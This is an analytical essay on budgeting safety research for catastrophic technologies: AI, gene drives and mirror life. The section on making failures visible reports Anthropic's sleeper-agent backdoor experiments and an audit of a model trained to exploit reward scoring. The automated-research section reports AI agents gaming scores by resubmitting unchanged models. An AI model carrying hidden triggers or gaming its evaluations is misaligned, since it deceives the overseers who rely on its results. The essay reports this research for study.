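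Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, such as a starting risk between 0 and 2 per cent. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in about 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent.

These figures come from a March 2025 draft. The abstract of the published chapter keeps the main claim that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. Dave Gilson (2026) still gives the average as just over 8 per cent in an article for Stanford's business school.

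The runs that call for nothing are those in which even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones shows that this happens, roughly, when

ξ × T × W < 1,

where T is the number of years until the danger arrives and W is what it would be worth to remove all the removable risk, measured in years of income. In the baseline, W is about 0.6. A life ten years from now is worth about 120 years of consumption after discounting, and half a per cent of 120 is 0.6. The product is then ½ × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If a year's GDP removed only a tenth of the removable risk instead of half, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. A starting risk of 0.12 per cent, the figure given by the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of 22 people, would also lead to zero.

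### A problem with the arithmetic

The condition includes T because ten years of spending remove more risk than one. But ten years also cost ten times as much, which Jones appears to have left out. Without T, the baseline product is 0.3, so the best budget is zero.

The baseline result fails a simple check because the spending costs about four times what it is worth. Spending 15.8 per cent of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 0.4 years of income if a life is worth 120 years of income. Jones suggests in the introduction that 5 to 10 per cent of income a year might be appropriate for a 1 per cent risk, before accounting for how effective the spending is, yet the model's baseline is 15.8 per cent to remove a third of that risk.

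If the full cost is counted, the first dollar in the baseline returns about 42 cents. Of the seven cases in the table, only the one that includes the value of a future generation would justify any spending, at about 5 per cent of GDP a year. The short formula needs the same correction. Its 1.8 per cent is a share of one year's income, so spreading it over ten years gives about 0.18 per cent a year, which is still about $56 billion a year for the United States, with its GDP of about $31 trillion.

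The short formula gives a budget of billions of dollars and the corrected model gives zero, largely because the first dollars reduce risk by different amounts in the two. With a constant η of 0.01, every doubling of the budget lowers the risk by the same proportion, even a doubling from $1 million to $2 million. The first dollars therefore reduce risk much more than later ones, whereas in the corrected model they reduce it barely more. The case for a large budget depends on what the first few billion dollars would achieve.

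### What safety would be worth

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a different question, which is how much people should be willing to pay to remove the risk from AI entirely. They compare a future in which AI is certainly safe and the economy grows very fast with one in which AI might kill everyone, and calculate how much consumption people could give up in the safe future before they were no better off. For a one-off chance p of immediate extinction, and a standard assumption about how the benefit of extra consumption tails off, their answer is equivalent to

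share of consumption = 1 − e^(−p × (ln C + g/r)).

In the paper's model, the share of consumption worth giving up every year, for ever, to avoid a probability p of extinction is 1 − exp(−p(ln C + g/r)). C is today's consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence, g is the growth rate with advanced AI, and r is the rate at which people discount the future. With the paper's figures, ln C is about 10.8. If growth is 30 per cent a year and the discount rate is 3 per cent, g/r is 10, and avoiding a 10 per cent chance of extinction is worth giving up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, for ever.

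That value of ln C implies that people now consume about 47,000 times what they need to make life worth living, which is hard to believe. But if the multiple is only 50, the answer is still about 75 per cent. Growiec and Prettner also try a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 per cent chance fifty years later. Removing both risks is still worth more than 10 per cent of consumption a year at every growth and discount rate they consider.

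They conclude that the world is vastly underinvesting in AI safety, but their calculation leaves out responsiveness, or how much the spending would reduce the risk. A patient might give up nearly everything for a cure and would still be foolish to pay for a drug that does not work. Their figures, like Jones's W, set an upper limit on what a complete remedy is worth, and a funder cannot determine a budget from that limit alone.

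Governments spend much less than such calculations imply they should. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones, Judith Chevalier (2025) compares his figures with American spending on planetary defence. She generously puts the cost at $3 billion and assumes that the work halved the risk, which she cautions is a back-of-the-envelope guess. Halving it would cut the chance that an asteroid kills the US population within ten years by about 1 in 83,000. That would save about 4,100 lives in expectation, at about $0.75 million each, a tenth of the value per life that Jones uses.

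Spending can be low even if people care a lot about preventing extinction. Chevalier suggests that the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge, and that countries may leave others to pay. If one country pays to prevent a global disaster, everyone else benefits for free. A national government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens will therefore spend too little, which is a reason for governments to share the cost of such research. Chevalier expects the problem to be worse for AI than for asteroids, because AI also brings immediate profits that a country may not want to give up.

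### Guessing what the money will do

Jones based his values for responsiveness on judgement, not on evidence about research. His 10 million runs show how the answer varies across the ranges he chose, but not whether those ranges are right. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put two question marks beside the value of 0.01 in the calculation and asked what the investment would consist of.

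Researchers can compare places or years with different budgets for a familiar hazard, but not for a hidden failure. Research on a hidden failure may not even address what will go wrong. Money could also make matters worse, for instance if a safety team's discoveries made a dangerous product more capable. One reader of the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) worried about what a sudden "tsunami of money" of $100 billion a year would do in a field whose members already accuse one another of increasing the danger.

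A funder can calculate how much research spending would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile, rather than guess how much it does. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. An extra $1 billion is therefore worth spending if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by at least 1 in 3.4 million. In Jones's baseline, the first $1 billion lowers it by only about 1 in 9 million. It would be worth spending if it were three times as effective as he assumes.

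Since nobody can tell 1 in 3 million from 1 in 9 million by intuition, it helps to break the effect of the money into steps that people can examine separately. Suppose that a system has a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic flaw. Tests would reveal the flaw with a detection probability, d, of 20 per cent, and the makers would then fix it half the time. The remaining risk is

1% × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9%.

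If research raises d to 30 per cent, the risk falls to 0.85 per cent. That is a reduction of 1 in 2,000, worth about $1.7 trillion. Even if the research had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising d that far, it would be worth up to $1.7 billion.

Each step calls for different evidence. Researchers can estimate d by planting flaws, although real ones may be harder to find. Engineers can test the fix. Whether the makers would delay a profitable product to apply it depends on law and incentives. A small study of these steps may be a better first use of the budget than a large research programme.

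### Mitigation is more than research

Jones's spending covers everything that lowers the risk, including research. He supports his figures with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, mostly in lost output as people stayed at home, to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of those infected. The equivalent for AI might include inspections, better security, stockpiles of medicine, or profits lost by releasing a system later. The United States spends about 3.5 per cent of GDP on all research and development, so 15.8 per cent could not be a research budget.

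How much of any such total should go to research depends on how the danger can be reduced. Suppose that an analysis supports spending $50 billion a year to reduce a danger. If the cheapest way to do so is to delay deployment by six months, nearly all of the $50 billion may be lost sales, with a few hundred million for research to determine when it is safe to continue. If no known precaution works, research may deserve most of the money. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk from AI would also change how quickly companies develop it, so the cost of safety is hard to separate from the pace of development.

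### Setting a share

Many institutions set a safety budget as a fixed share of what they spend on the technology. The best-known precedent is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA that ran from 1990 to 2003. Its American funders, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, set aside 3 to 5 per cent of their yearly project budgets to study ethical, legal and social questions, such as whether employers might misuse genetic tests.

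A safety research budget set as a share of development spending is easy to announce and check, grows with the technology, and requires no estimate of the risk. But development costs are a poor guide to danger. A gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population, might cost a laboratory $10 million to develop. Five per cent of that is $500,000, which would pay for only a few years of ecological fieldwork. An expensive but harmless project would get far more safety money than it needed.

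Proposals for AI safety have called for much larger shares. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (*Science*, 2024), by Yoshua Bengio and others, calls on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. Growiec and Prettner cite the article's estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety.

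How much money a third represents depends on what counts as the research budget. Lashkari puts all AI investment in the United States at about 1 per cent of GDP. A third of that would be roughly $100 billion a year, but much of the investment goes on buildings and chips. A third of spending on researchers and their experiments would be much less. Companies can also reach a target by relabelling other work as safety research. Work that stops a chatbot from giving rude answers improves the product and may count as safety, though it does little about hidden failures.

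OpenAI's pledge of July 2023 shows how a research budget set as a share can fail to keep pace with a company's growth. The company pledged to devote, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much cleverer than people. Because the pledge didn't cover computing power secured later, the promised amount would not grow with the company. If OpenAI's total later rose tenfold, the pledge would come to only 2 per cent of it.

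The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to the 20 per cent of computing power OpenAI had pledged, and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had published neither a yearly schedule nor the total to which the 20 per cent applied, so outsiders could not check its progress. A useful pledge would include both, define which work counts, and give an auditor access to the accounts.

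A tax could provide a share of funding that companies cannot quietly withdraw. According to Gilson, Jones has suggested taxing the specialised chips that run AI systems and using the revenue for safety research. Funding would then rise with the computing power in use, although that is only a slightly better measure of the danger than research spending.

### What AI safety receives now

No published total covers all AI safety research. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in 2026, gives rough figures for philanthropy. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, with about $400 million in 2025. The available estimates measure different things:

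| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner, for 2020 | $50 million | Work on catastrophic risks from AI |
| *AI safety funder bulletin*, for 2025 | About $540 million | Philanthropic grants, including policy and training |
| *AI safety funder bulletin*, for 2026 | About $1.8 billion | Expected grants, partly extrapolated |

The totals for 2025 and 2026 are sums of the bulletin's rows, which count some money twice because funders give to one another. The 2026 figure is especially uncertain. It includes an expected $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $350 million from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy. The compilers estimated the Longview amount by doubling its total for the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, accounts for another $250 million.

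These figures leave out governments and the companies' own safety teams. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. If that was still true in 2025, the total excluding the companies' internal spending was more than $1 billion. The same analysis counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups, whose investors expect a profit. Companies do not publish comparable figures for their internal work, so the full total could be several times larger.

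Even $1.8 billion is only about 0.006 per cent of American GDP. It is about a thirtieth of the $56 billion that the corrected short formula gives, and less than a hundredth of the 1 per cent that Jones recommends.

### How fast a field can grow

A small field cannot use a large sum at once because it has too few people to do the work. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 400 people worked on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, which is growth of roughly 40 per cent a year. Both numbers are rough because they depend on guesses about what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on safety, and one reader thought the count was probably much too low.

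One per cent of American GDP, $310 billion a year, would pay for 310,000 people even at $1 million each for salary, computing and support. Starting from 1,100 people, the field would need about 17 years to reach that size if it grew 40 per cent a year, and about eight years if it doubled every year. Experienced researchers have to train the newcomers and judge their work, which leaves less time for their own research.

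A funder who spends faster than new researchers can learn the field may bid up the salaries of those already in it, or pay for weak projects because the good ones already have funding. Philanthropic grants for AI safety may more than triple in 2026, while the workforce has been growing by about 40 per cent a year. Some of the extra money can go on computing, which a funder can buy much more quickly than skill. Higher pay can also attract engineers from neighbouring fields, although they still need time to learn which problems matter.

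A sudden rise in research funding can do damage when the growth stops. The US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003. Universities built laboratories and trained more scientists, but the budget then stopped growing. Within a few years, an applicant's chance of winning a grant was lower than before the doubling, and young researchers found it especially hard to start their own laboratories.

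For AI safety, this limit may matter more over the next decade than the right answer to Jones's formula. If the field grew 40 per cent a year, it would have about 32,000 people by 2035 and could use about $32 billion a year, at $1 million per person. Someone who accepts the corrected figure of $56 billion would therefore want the field to grow about as fast as it could for the whole decade, while those who doubt that research lowers the risk would first want evidence that it does. Both have reason to pay now for training, shared equipment and ways of measuring d, which cost little compared with these totals.

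## Choosing which kinds of research to fund

A funder with a fixed budget can reduce the same danger in several ways. One team might build a better test for a fault, another might design the fault out, and a third might make sure that it does little damage. Five kinds of research are available:

- making failures visible before deployment
- preventing failures by design or proof
- containing failures and making them reversible
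- monitoring a technology after release and recovering from any harm
- studying whether anyone should build it at all

The example that introduced the value of information helps to compare them. A danger has a 5 per cent chance of being real and would cost 100, but spending 10 would avert it for certain. The only available test has a probability, d, of 0.05 of detecting the danger if it is real. The expected cost is then 5 − 4.5 × 0.05 = 4.775, excluding the price of the test.

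Research that raised d to 0.5 would lower the expected cost to 2.75, and containment that halved the loss would lower it to 2.4. If research cut the price of protection from 10 to 4, protection would cost less than the expected loss of 5, so the decision-maker would buy it at once and pay 4. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a danger that has a 20 per cent chance of being real:

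| Result of the research | Saving if the danger is 5% likely | Saving if it is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| d rises from 0.05 to 0.5 | 2.025 | 0 |
| The loss halves | 2.375 | 0.4 |
| Protection costs 4 instead of 10 | 0.775 | 6 |

The numbers are illustrative, and small changes to them can alter the ranking. At 20 per cent, the decision-maker would buy protection whatever the test result, so a better test saves nothing and cheaper protection moves from last place to first. Even at 5 per cent, the better test comes first if research can raise d above about 0.58, and cheaper protection beats halving the loss if its price falls below 2.4. The ranking also depends on the cost of the research. If raising d costs 1 and halving the loss costs 2, the better test has the larger net saving.

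### Making failures visible earlier

To find out how good a test is, a tester needs faults to try it on. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to have a fault they had chosen. The models wrote sound computer code when a request gave the year as 2023, but inserted weaknesses that an attacker could use when it gave the year as 2024. The fault survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. One method, which searches for requests that set off bad behaviour and trains the model against them, taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they behaved well in more of the tests while keeping the fault.

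If auditors find 15 of 20 faults planted in this way, d is about 75 per cent for such faults, although with only 20 trials it could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 91 per cent.

Planted faults also let researchers test interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A second Anthropic team applied a simple statistical filter to the internal signals of the models with the 2024 trigger, without needing to know what the trigger was. Given one case in which a model was about to misbehave and one in which it was not, the filter correctly identified which was which more than 99 per cent of the time.

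In a blind trial in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring of chatbots, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only converse with it, did not. Because the successful teams had both kinds of access, the trial does not show how much interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, contributed.

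A planted fault may differ from one that arises naturally. The Anthropic team warned that its filter may have worked so well because of how its colleagues had planted the fault. A natural fault might have no single trigger and might not leave such a clear signal, in which case d measured on planted faults would be too high for natural ones. Researchers can check for this by planting the same fault in several ways. If d drops sharply when the method changes, a funder should not rely on it for natural faults.

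A field trial of solar geoengineering that is small enough to be harmless is too small to be informative, but volcanic eruptions provide some of the missing evidence at full scale. In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed a haze that reflected sunlight. Early in 1992 the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues correctly forecast that the world would cool by about half a degree Celsius. Kevin Trenberth and Aiguo Dai found in 2007 that rainfall over land and the flow of rivers into the sea had also fallen sharply in the year after the eruption, which suggests that geoengineering could cause droughts.

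The haze from Pinatubo's eruption cleared within a few years, while a geoengineering programme might run for decades, long enough for oceans and ecosystems to respond. An El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that shifts rainfall, was also under way, so researchers had to separate its effects from the eruption's. A funder could pay to keep balloons and aircraft ready for the next eruption.

### Preventing failures by design or proof

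A mathematical proof can cover every input to a program, including those that no tester would think to try. But the proof applies only to a formal description of the system, and writing that description has usually taken so much skilled labour that engineers have reserved proofs for small, critical programs.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research, is trying to make proofs much easier to produce. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that began in 2024. The programme originally aimed to show that a "gatekeeper" could let a powerful AI system act only when the action was mathematically guaranteed to be safe enough.

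Such a guarantee has three parts. The first is a model of the system, such as an electricity grid and its controller. The second is a specification, such as a limit on how much the controller may raise the chance of a blackout compared with doing nothing. The third is a certificate, which is evidence that the model meets the specification. For a marble rolling in a bowl, the certificate could be the fact that friction always reduces the marble's energy. This shows that the marble will come to rest at the bottom, without anyone tracing every path it could take. Certificates are often hard to find but easy to check, so an untrusted AI system can search for them and a small, trusted program can check them.

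ARIA has since cancelled the programme's £18 million award for developing specialised AI. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme director, thought he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he expected ordinary commercial AI to acquire many of the same abilities soon. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million into open-source tools for writing and checking proofs, and made cybersecurity the first application. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

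The new plan has a precedent in HACMS, an earlier American military programme. Its verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, one of them a helicopter. But the labour of writing proofs grew steeply with the size of the system, and ARIA hopes that AI can now do most of it. The teams it funds will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system they verify. By late 2026 ARIA had not yet named the winners of its first cybersecurity competition, so it was too early for evidence that AI had made large proofs practical.

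Ammann recognises that when machines write the proofs, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to get right. A proof that a firewall blocks every forbidden message does not protect against a harmful message that nobody thought to forbid. Proof therefore suits failures that somebody can describe in advance and is a poor defence against a new mechanism of harm.

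### Containment and reversibility

Containment can help with failures that no one has described, because it does not depend on knowing what will go wrong. Gene drive research is a good example of designing containment into a technology.

An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half of its offspring. It passes a gene drive to nearly all of them, because the drive cuts the matching chromosome and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. The drive can therefore spread through a wild population even if it does the animals some harm. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pioneered the use of the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make gene drives in 2013, according to Ornes in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. A few escaped insects could start the spread, so even a small field trial of a self-sustaining drive might affect animals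 far beyond the trial.

A *self-limiting gene drive* gradually loses its ability to spread. In one design, called a split drive, the gene for the cutting enzyme is elsewhere in the animal's DNA and passes to only half of a carrier's offspring, as ordinary genes do. The rest of the drive can copy itself only in animals that also have the enzyme. If 10 per cent of a population carries the enzyme gene at first and carriers leave 10 per cent fewer offspring than other animals, only about 1 per cent will carry it after 20 generations, and the drive will have almost stopped copying itself.

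In 2020 Ming Li and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reported split gene drives in *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads dengue. Up to 94 per cent of offspring inherited the drive, compared with the usual 50 per cent. They measured inheritance in laboratory mosquitoes but used mathematical models to predict that the drive would stay local and fade in the wild.

When a drive is designed to fade, people must release more insects, and release them repeatedly, to get the same effect. The limit can also fail. Esvelt's group has proposed longer chains of genes in which each one drives the next until the chain runs out, but it warned that a rare rearrangement of the DNA could join the chain into a loop that sustains itself. A gene's effects may also remain after the gene disappears. If a drive wiped out an insect on an island, a bird that fed on it might not return. The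 loss in the worked example should therefore be whatever damage would remain after the drive had faded.

### Monitoring and recovery after release

Some failures are too rare for any affordable trial to detect, but people can catch them early in use. In August 1998 American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one of about 4,600 given a placebo had developed a dangerous folding of the bowel, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

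Doctors then reported cases to a national database of suspected vaccine injuries. After 15 reports, officials suspended use of the vaccine in July 1999, less than a year after licensing it, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later studies estimated the risk at about 1 in 10,000. The failure led the makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines to test each on more than 60,000 infants.

Monitoring worked because the database already existed, the injury was distinctive and usually appeared within two weeks, and doctors could simply stop giving the vaccine. Without any one of these, far more infants might have been hurt. The share of the harm that monitoring prevents is roughly

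chance of noticing × chance that somebody acts × share of the harm still avoidable.

If a system detects 90 per cent of failures, but nine-tenths of the damage is done by the time it detects them, it prevents only 9 per cent of the harm, even if its operators always act.

Withdrawing a product to recover from a failure can also do harm. When the rotavirus vaccine was withdrawn, rotavirus was killing roughly half a million children a year, mostly in poor countries, where the vaccine would have prevented far more deaths than it caused. Those countries had to wait until the mid-2000s for a replacement. Funders of monitoring should therefore also pay to find out who would be harmed if a product were withdrawn.

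### Studying whether to build it at all

For a few technologies, we might not recover from the first failure, so the most useful research may be into whether to stop developing them. The clearest recent example is *mirror life*. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed components and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

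Nobody has made one. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argued from known biology that one could be catastrophic:

1. **It could feed.** Common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so their mirror versions could too.
2. **It could get into the body.** Bacteria constantly pass through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them.
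3. **The immune system might not respond.** In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that alert immune cells, and did not reliably lead to antibodies.
4. **Few natural enemies could stop it.** The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it.

Most of the evidence comes from separate molecules and ordinary bacteria, so the conclusion about a whole mirror organism is an inference. The 38 authors could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. Most were sceptical of the danger at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria.

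They also found containment inadequate. Scientists could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient that exists only in laboratories, but it might evolve a way round this, and another laboratory could fairly easily remove the safeguard. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients or crops, but nobody could distribute them throughout the world's ecosystems. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) adds that there would be few reliable warning signs and that defence might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeded.

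Funders have supported both efforts to build mirror cells and research into their dangers. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that aimed to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. Ornes reports that in the same year Open Philanthropy began funding Esvelt's work on biosecurity, which included mirror life, after someone in its biosecurity group suggested looking into the danger.

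After the 2024 warning, scientists moved faster than governments. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that no one should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. The organisers wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria had halted. Several American funders said they would not pay for such work. Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, went no further than adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. A UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium, but Ireland found none in place by February 2026.

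Scientists still disagree about the danger of mirror bacteria. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that they would compete badly and were unlikely to survive well, and that the alarm was premature. Other researchers point out that some of the sugars immune systems use to distinguish the body's own cells from foreign ones already vary in handedness between species. Computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but the evidence on immunity is less certain. Scientists can investigate immunity with individual mirror molecules, without building an organism or anything that would help to build one. This research is unusually good value for a funder because the experiments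 are fairly simple and the result could change the decision.

Deciding what else to stop is harder. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would help manufacturers produce long-lasting drugs, but it would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

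In the worked example, not building the technology avoids the whole expected cost of 4.775, so it is the better choice if the technology's benefits are worth less than that. Mirror bacteria are an easy case because Adamala and colleagues see few benefits that chemists could not obtain in other ways. The choice is harder for AI or a malaria gene drive, whose benefits could be very large. A decision not to build restrains only those who accept it, and Kalra and colleagues expect that some people may go ahead because they reject the warnings, trust their own safeguards or want a weapon.

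### Automated safety research

AI systems have begun to do some safety research, which changes what a funder needs to pay people for. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known faults in language models, including flattery, deception and giving in to requests designed to get round the rules. For each fault, five copies of an agent worked for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model in runs of about half an hour and sharing the results.

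The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. A rise from 60 to 80 per cent on a test closes half the gap. They combined the scores from each fault's three to five tests using a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. Closing 90 per cent of the gap on one test and 10 per cent on another gives a score of 30 per cent, whereas the ordinary average would be 50. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen.

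Twenty-eight human researchers with experience of AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average, and cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents were also caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance.

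People had already named all ten faults and written tests for them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to improve without a test, so the method does not yet help with failures that are unknown or too rare to measure. When agents worked towards only one test, their improvements did not carry over to other tests, so each fault needs several.

If these results hold up, fixing a known fault will become much cheaper, and finding new ones will be the scarce skill. A funder could then move money from human work on familiar faults to people who look for unfamiliar ones and turn what they find into tests. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the faults of the next generation of AI from those of earlier generations. Researchers could check such predictions against faults that have already appeared, but the model might still miss a wholly new kind of fault.

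### Speeding up the protection

A funder can also influence the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that societies should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, a strategy known as *differential technological development*. It does not require stopping any technology permanently. A vaccine could save millions more people if it arrived a year before an engineered virus rather than a year after.

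The main objection is that safety research can also advance the dangerous capability. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues published a way of training AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour, partly to help make such systems safe. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off a commercial race. ARIA openly expects its proof tools to advance AI capabilities too, since AI companies will be free to use them to make their models better at formal reasoning. It regards this as a benefit because better models will make the tools more useful.

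Whether such a project is worthwhile depends on the size of the two effects. Suppose the research lowers the chance of a disaster from each new system from 5 per cent to 4 per cent, but also makes the systems useful enough that companies build 30 per cent more of them. The expected number of disasters rises by 4 per cent, because 1.3 × 4 is 5.2, compared with 5 before. If companies built only 10 per cent more, the expected number would fall by 12 per cent.

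The effect of a grant also depends on what would happen without it. If companies would have developed the same capability a few months later, the grant adds little danger, but may also add little safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* argues that companies will fix visible faults, such as a chatbot that gives customers bad advice, because those cost them money. It predicts that they will neglect expensive basic research into how models acquire unexpected abilities, and dangers that arise when many AI agents interact. Public and charitable money is therefore more likely to make a difference in these areas.

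A funder can sometimes write grant terms that allow protective research but prohibit the steps that would create the danger. Adamala and colleagues support research on detecting mirror bacteria and defending against them, on condition that nobody makes a mirror bacterium or any of its key precursors. A funder can set this condition because biologists can list the precursors. In AI, the same experiment often teaches researchers both how to control a model and how to make it more capable, so a funder may have to weigh the benefits and risks of each project separately.

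## Dividing the budget when probabilities cannot be agreed

A better test for a hidden failure can be worth more than cheaper protection if the danger is 5 per cent likely, and worth nothing if it is 20 per cent likely. Advisers who disagree about the probability will therefore disagree about how to divide a research budget. Under deep uncertainty, more discussion may never resolve their disagreement, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament showed. The funder still has to spend the money, and can look for a division that would work tolerably well whichever adviser is right.

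### One budget and three futures

Suppose that a foundation has a fixed sum for research into the failures of a new technology. It could spend everything on testing, on prevention or on containment, or split the money evenly among them. Its advisers can imagine three futures. The dangerous failures may show up early, when better tests would catch them. They may stay hidden but be preventable by better design. Or they may stay hidden in a way that only containment can help with. The table gives the loss that would remain in each case (the numbers are invented):

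| Plan | Failures show early | Hidden but preventable | Hidden, only containment helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All testing | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| All prevention | 30 | 20 | 85 |
| All containment | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Even split | 20 | 40 | 55 |

The even split does better than the average of the three specialised plans in every future, though it is never the best plan. It beats the average because the first money spent on each kind of research usually achieves the most. If failures show early, for example, the split loses 20, while the specialised plans lose about 27 on average.

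### Trying several sets of probabilities

The simplest method is to calculate each plan's expected loss using each adviser's probabilities in turn. Suppose one adviser is 80 per cent sure that failures will show early, a second thinks it 60 per cent likely that they are hidden but preventable, and a third thinks it 60 per cent likely that only containment will help. Each divides the remaining probability equally between the other two futures.

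| Adviser's main expectation | All testing | All prevention | All containment | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures show early (80%) | 25 | 34.5 | 41 | 25.5 |
| Hidden but preventable (60%) | 68 | 35 | 46 | 39 |
| Only containment helps (60%) | 72 | 61 | 42 | 45 |

Each adviser prefers a different specialised plan, but all three rank the split second, and none thinks it is more than 4 worse than their favourite. By contrast, the adviser who expects preventable failures thinks spending the whole budget on testing is 33 worse than the best plan. The three could therefore agree on the split while still disagreeing about the probabilities.

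The funder can also calculate how confident someone would have to be to reject the split. Let p be the probability that failures show early, and divide the remaining probability equally between the other two futures. Spending everything on testing then has an expected loss of 10p + 85(1 − p), and the split has one of 20p + 47.5(1 − p). Testing is better only if p is at least 79 per cent. The other plans require much less confidence. Someone who thinks it more likely than not that only containment will help should put everything into containment, and the same goes for prevention.

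So the split is a good compromise among people who are unsure which future is coming, but it serves a funder with decent evidence poorly. For instance, if engineers had found nearly all the serious faults in similar systems by testing them before release, that would be a reason to believe the 79 per cent figure.

### Minimax regret

A funder can choose without using probabilities. *Regret* is the gap between the result of the choice made and the best result available in the future that came about. If failures turn out to be hidden but preventable, putting the whole budget into testing loses 80 when prevention would have lost 20, so its regret is 60. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, a rule called *minimax regret*.

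| Plan | Failures show early | Hidden but preventable | Hidden, only containment helps | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All testing | 0 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| All prevention | 20 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| All containment | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Even split | 10 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

The split is again the best plan. An older rule, from the mathematician Abraham Wald, is to choose the plan with the least bad worst case. That rule favours spending everything on containment, which never loses more than 50, while the split could lose 55. Wald's rule suits a funder who could not survive a loss above 50, whereas minimax regret suits one who will have to explain the allocation afterwards.

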